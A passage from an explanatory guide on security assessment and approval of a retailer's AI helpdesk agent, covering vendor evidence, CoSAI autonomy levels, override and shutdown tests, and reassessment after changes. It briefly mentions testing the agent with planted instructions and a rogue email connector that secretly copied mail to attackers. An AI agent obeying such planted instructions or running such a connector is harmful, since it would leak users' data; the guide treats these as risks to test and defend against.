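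The security team then reports what failed, what the manager has fixed and what remains. NIST asks for a plan with tasks, resources and dates for the unfinished repairs. In this case, the remaining risks might be that a worker sends a misleading reply, that an attacker finds wording the testers did not try, and that a worker who changes jobs can still find tickets for a week afterward.

The director can refuse these risks, accept them, or accept them with conditions. She might approve the agent for six months, during office hours only, while the vendor shortens the delay in updating permissions. If the manager signed instead, the person who most wants the agent would be accepting the risks for everyone else.

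### What a platform certificate covers

The platform vendor may offer a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether the vendor's controls worked over a period, usually several months. CoSAI lists this report among the minimum evidence a company should get from an agent platform vendor, along with documents on how agents behave and how people can override them. The report can replace some of the retailer's work, but much of the assessment concerns choices that the vendor's auditor never examined.

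| Step | What evidence about the platform can cover | What the retailer must still assess |
|---|---|---|
| List tools and stores | How the vendor manages its tool catalogue | Which tools and data this agent has |
| Record identities | How the platform protects tokens | Which account each connector uses |
| Obtain data owners' agreement | Nothing | All of it |
| Trace paths | How the vendor separates its customers' data | This agent's combination of connectors |
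| Plant instructions | The vendor's general tests | The agent with its own tools and instructions |
| Test revocation and shutdown | Whether the platform's stop command works | The retailer's own connectors and accounts |
| Accept the remaining risk | Nothing | All of it |

A catalogue listing is much weaker evidence, as OX Security showed with its test connector. According to Errico and colleagues, even the official MCP registry asked publishers only to prove that they controlled a code repository or web domain.

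### How much evidence is enough?

CoSAI asks for more evidence as an agent moves up its autonomy scale, from L0, where people do everything, to L5, where they only review results.

| Level | Evidence | Tests of human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | A list of authorized tools and ordinary application logs | None required |
| L2–L3 | The same, plus proof that approvals (L2) or limits on the agent (L3) work, and records of its reasoning and attempts to cross boundaries | Override tests every quarter |
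| L4–L5 | Permission lists with regular reviews, full logs of actions and messages between agents, and tests of escalation procedures | Shutdown tests monthly or after each deployment |

At L5, organisations should also monitor the agent continuously and run simulated attacks at least quarterly.

The helpdesk agent would need quarterly override tests while a worker approves each reset (L2), and monthly shutdown tests if the retailer later lets it run overnight (L4). CoSAI also wants companies to check each quarter whether any agent at L3 or above is still classified correctly, which could catch an agent that has gradually gained more freedom.

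Risk doesn't depend only on autonomy, though. If autonomy alone determined how much evidence was required, an agent that summarises public product reviews overnight would need far more than one that answers staff questions from the whole customer database, even though the second could do more harm. NIST's levels avoid this problem because they depend on the possible harm. The retailer could use whichever scale requires more evidence for each agent.

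### When to assess again

NIST defines a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. After such a change, the assessor tests the affected controls and reuses earlier results for the rest. For the helpdesk agent, that would mean roughly this:

| Change | Who knows first | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The connector provider or the person who adds it | The tool list, data owners' agreement, paths and tests for that tool |
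| A wider scope or a new account | The identity team or database administrator | The identity record, data owners' agreement and control tests |
| A model update | The model provider or platform vendor | The planted instructions |
| A changed connector | The connector provider | The tool list, identity record and tests for that connector |
| More autonomy or a new purpose | The application owner | Data owners' agreement, approval and shutdown tests, and acceptance of the risk |
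| An incident or a new kind of attack | The security team | The affected paths |

NIST also counts a change of authorizing official as one of the triggers. A new director of customer service would have to review the evidence and accept the risk herself, or set new conditions.

In several of these cases, a supplier knows about the change before the retailer does. Errico and colleagues describe an unofficial connector for Postmark, an email service, that secretly sent attackers a copy of every email. Because a connector can change after approval, Docker (2025) ties each connector it builds for its catalogue to a specific version of the source code, so customers know which code they are running. The retailer can do the same with its database connector and install a new version only after testing it.

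The retailer cannot pin the version of the vendor's hosted connector, so it needs notice of changes. NIST (2021) says contracts can require service providers to send regular security reports and identify changes they have made or plan to make. The retailer also needs to know which of its agents a change affects. Harvard University's *Best Practices* recommends an inventory of AI systems and their owners, which the security team could use to find out whom to call.

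Some suppliers will still change things without notice. The retailer can partly protect itself by running its planted tickets automatically every week, since a sudden rise in failures would suggest something has changed. An expiry date on the director's approval ensures somebody reviews the agent again even if the weekly tests show no problems.
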